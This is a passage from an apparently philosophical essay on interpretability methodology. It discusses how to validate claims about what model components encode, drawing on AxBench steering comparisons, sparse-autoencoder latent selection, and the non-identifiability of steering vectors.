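0. What researchers find depends partly on how they measure it. For example, the apparent importance of a component can vary with how they corrupt the input and how they score the output.
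1. The choice to explain something in terms of neurons, features, circuits or whole populations is a hypothesis. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could decode what task an animal was doing even after they left out every neuron that was selective on its own.
2. A system may not use all the information it represents. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.
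3. Showing that a component affects a behaviour does not show what it contributes. When experimenters suddenly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along.
4. Knowing what each component does is not the same as knowing how the components depend on each other. In mice preparing to move, activity in one hemisphere recovered after experimenters briefly silenced it. It did not recover by the end of the waiting period when they silenced both, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
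5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider their original choice of what to study. In some language models, the algorithm for a task stays fairly constant across sizes even when different components carry it out.

Hu and colleagues describe this process as recursive because the fifth principle leads back to the first. But repeating a procedure does not always bring anyone closer to an answer. Suppose someone wants the square root of 2 and starts with a guess of 1. If they keep replacing the guess x with 2/x, they get 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on forever. If they keep replacing it with the average of x and 2/x, they get 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. If they start from −1, the same averaging method takes them to −1.4142, which also solves x² = 2. A method can therefore converge and still leave open which of two answers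 to accept.

Hu and colleagues give no rule for when to stop and no measure of how far an account is from being right. Their procedure need not be circular, because an intervention or a comparison between networks can overturn an earlier conclusion. The fifth principle works much like Regnault's test and would expose a claim that depended on one random starting point. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that researchers who begin with different interpretations will end with the same one. It seems best to treat the procedure as a list of ways to find mistakes.

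Erramilli gives a stopping rule for predictions of how much components affect an output. After correcting their simple estimates, researchers move to a more complicated model only if the remaining error on new interventions is larger than the noise and the new model reliably reduces that error. For refusals by the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, simple estimates that added up the separate effects accounted for 98.3% of the variation across new interventions. Adding interactions between pairs of components did not detectably improve the predictions, so researchers following the rule would keep the simple estimates. In a task for GPT-2 small, adding an interaction did improve the predictions.

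This rule works because researchers can measure the error in a predicted effect, which they can't do in the same way for a claim such as "unit 12 encodes curves". Scientists couldn't directly measure the error in a temperature either, but temperature readings had to fit quantitative laws about gases and heat, and readings from a poor scale would eventually fail to fit. Researchers have few laws of that kind against which to check encoding claims.

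### AxBench

People also trust thermometers because they are useful. Interpretability researchers have hoped that people could come to trust encoding claims in the same way, by using them to control models. The most direct test is steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations, or raises the value of a latent, to make the model write about a chosen concept.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder latents. For each concept, they tested how well a method could detect it in a text and how well the method could make the model include it in answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The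 steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the score zero. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
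| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than subtracting one average from another, and far worse than prompting the model. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled texts to choose the autoencoders' latents made detection much better but did not improve steering. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, scored 0.914 on detection, so good detection scores in this test are weak evidence about the model's own representations.

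Wu and colleagues blame the autoencoders' results partly on their labels. A language model wrote these labels, and they often describe single words when a more abstract concept would be better.

### The reply to AxBench

Defenders of autoencoders have focused on which latents to use. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept only latents with a high output score, which measures how strongly a latent affects the model's output. In one of the two layers tested in the larger model, the remaining latents steered better than any other method that works on activations, and in the other they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

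In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels as well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for latents active on posts with a given tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tried 20 steering strengths for each latent, using 20 instructions. On several sites, the latents steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, which had scored around 0.6 on that model in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, though the latents nearly matched it on the concept rating alone.

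This is a considerable improvement, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the layers and concepts were different. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because simple topics are easier to write about. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports an average score of 0.140 without filtering on 500 of AxBench's original pairs of concepts and latents. Its own method of choosing latents did 23.2% better across different numbers of latents kept, but this is still far below prompting.

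### Why steering does not show what a direction represents

Jørgensen and Hansen say that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label of a latent. In one example, they amplified an "alcohol" latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much. The latent clearly had something to do with alcohol, but "health advice about drinking" fits that answer at least as well as "alcohol". When they amplified a "Spain" latent, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave it zero for the concept, which Jørgensen and Hansen count as the judge's mistake. They may be right, but the latent could also stand for the Spanish language rather than Spain.

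A direction can also cause a behaviour without representing the behaviour's topic. Tickling makes people laugh, but the nerves involved do not represent jokes. Similarly, pushing activations along a direction might make later layers produce words about bridges even if the value along that direction carries no information about bridges on ordinary inputs. According to Mechanistic Validity, researchers often raise a latent to five or ten times its typical value, so the effect may not reflect what the latent normally does.

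If a latent's description is a good guide to what the latent does, better descriptions should go with better steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this by scoring 90 sparse autoencoders on how well a language model could describe their latents and how well those latents steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when they kept only the latents that changed the model's predictions most.

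Many different steering vectors can also have the same effect on a model's output. Suppose the output is 3h₁ + 0h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are activations. Adding the vector (1, 0) to the activations raises the output by 3, and so does adding (1, 5). A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell which vector to call the model's representation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for real models. For small changes, adding a vector v changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of the output's sensitivities to each activation. If J sends some other vector v₀ to zero, then:

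J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives a vector with the same effect, so infinitely many vectors fit the evidence as well as v does. In theory, varied prompts could rule out many of them, because J changes from prompt to prompt and a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the problem persisted across the kinds of prompt they tried.

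They also tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two language models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector usually made a negligible difference to the trait, with an average effect of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Vectors from two different methods also had similar effects, although the cosine of the angle between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction. In the most extreme case, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions. However, two vectors that barely changed sentiment would also have similar effects, which weakens this evidence.

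### What a pragmatist can answer

A pragmatist could reply that steering would not work if the model did not represent the concept at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports this reply. It holds that no method can steer the model towards a concept from a layer that does not yet represent it. It also finds that steering works when the concept aligns with the way the model turns activations into words.

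But its explanation of steering treats this last stage as roughly linear. If C is the calculation that turns an activation h into scores for words, and d is the steering vector, then:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The effect of steering is C(d), which depends only on the vector d. If a researcher obtained d by subtracting the average activations for one group of prompts from those for another in the same layer, successful steering is some evidence that the layer already distinguished the two groups. If the researcher instead searched for any vector that raised the probability of "bridge", success would show only that later layers can respond to such a vector by making the word more likely.

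A bolder pragmatist might give up the encoding claim and say only that amplifying this latent makes the model write about alcohol. Anyone can check that by reading the answers, so no regress of encoding claims arises. For many purposes this weaker claim may be enough. A brewer who always heats the mash to the same mark on an alcohol thermometer can make consistent beer, even if the thermometer reads 44 where a mercury one would read 50. The consistent beer is not evidence that alcohol expands evenly. Similarly, successful steering does not justify the encoding claim that the pragmatist gave up.

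As with the no-miracles argument, success is good evidence only if rival claims would have led to failure. The high scores for prompting in AxBench show that people can control a model very well without any claim about its latents, so control in general is a weak test. Using a latent's label to predict something surprising would be a better test. If a latent encodes Spain, for example, setting it to zero should make the model worse at questions about Madrid, but not at Spanish grammar or questions about Mexico. Changing a neighbouring latent should not have the same effect.

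Such tests are rare. Mechanistic Validity lists nine combinations of intervention and task that would help show whether a latent has a specific role, and finds that even for the best-studied latents, researchers have data on only two. They have measured how removing the latent and how amplifying it affect performance on the task that its label describes.
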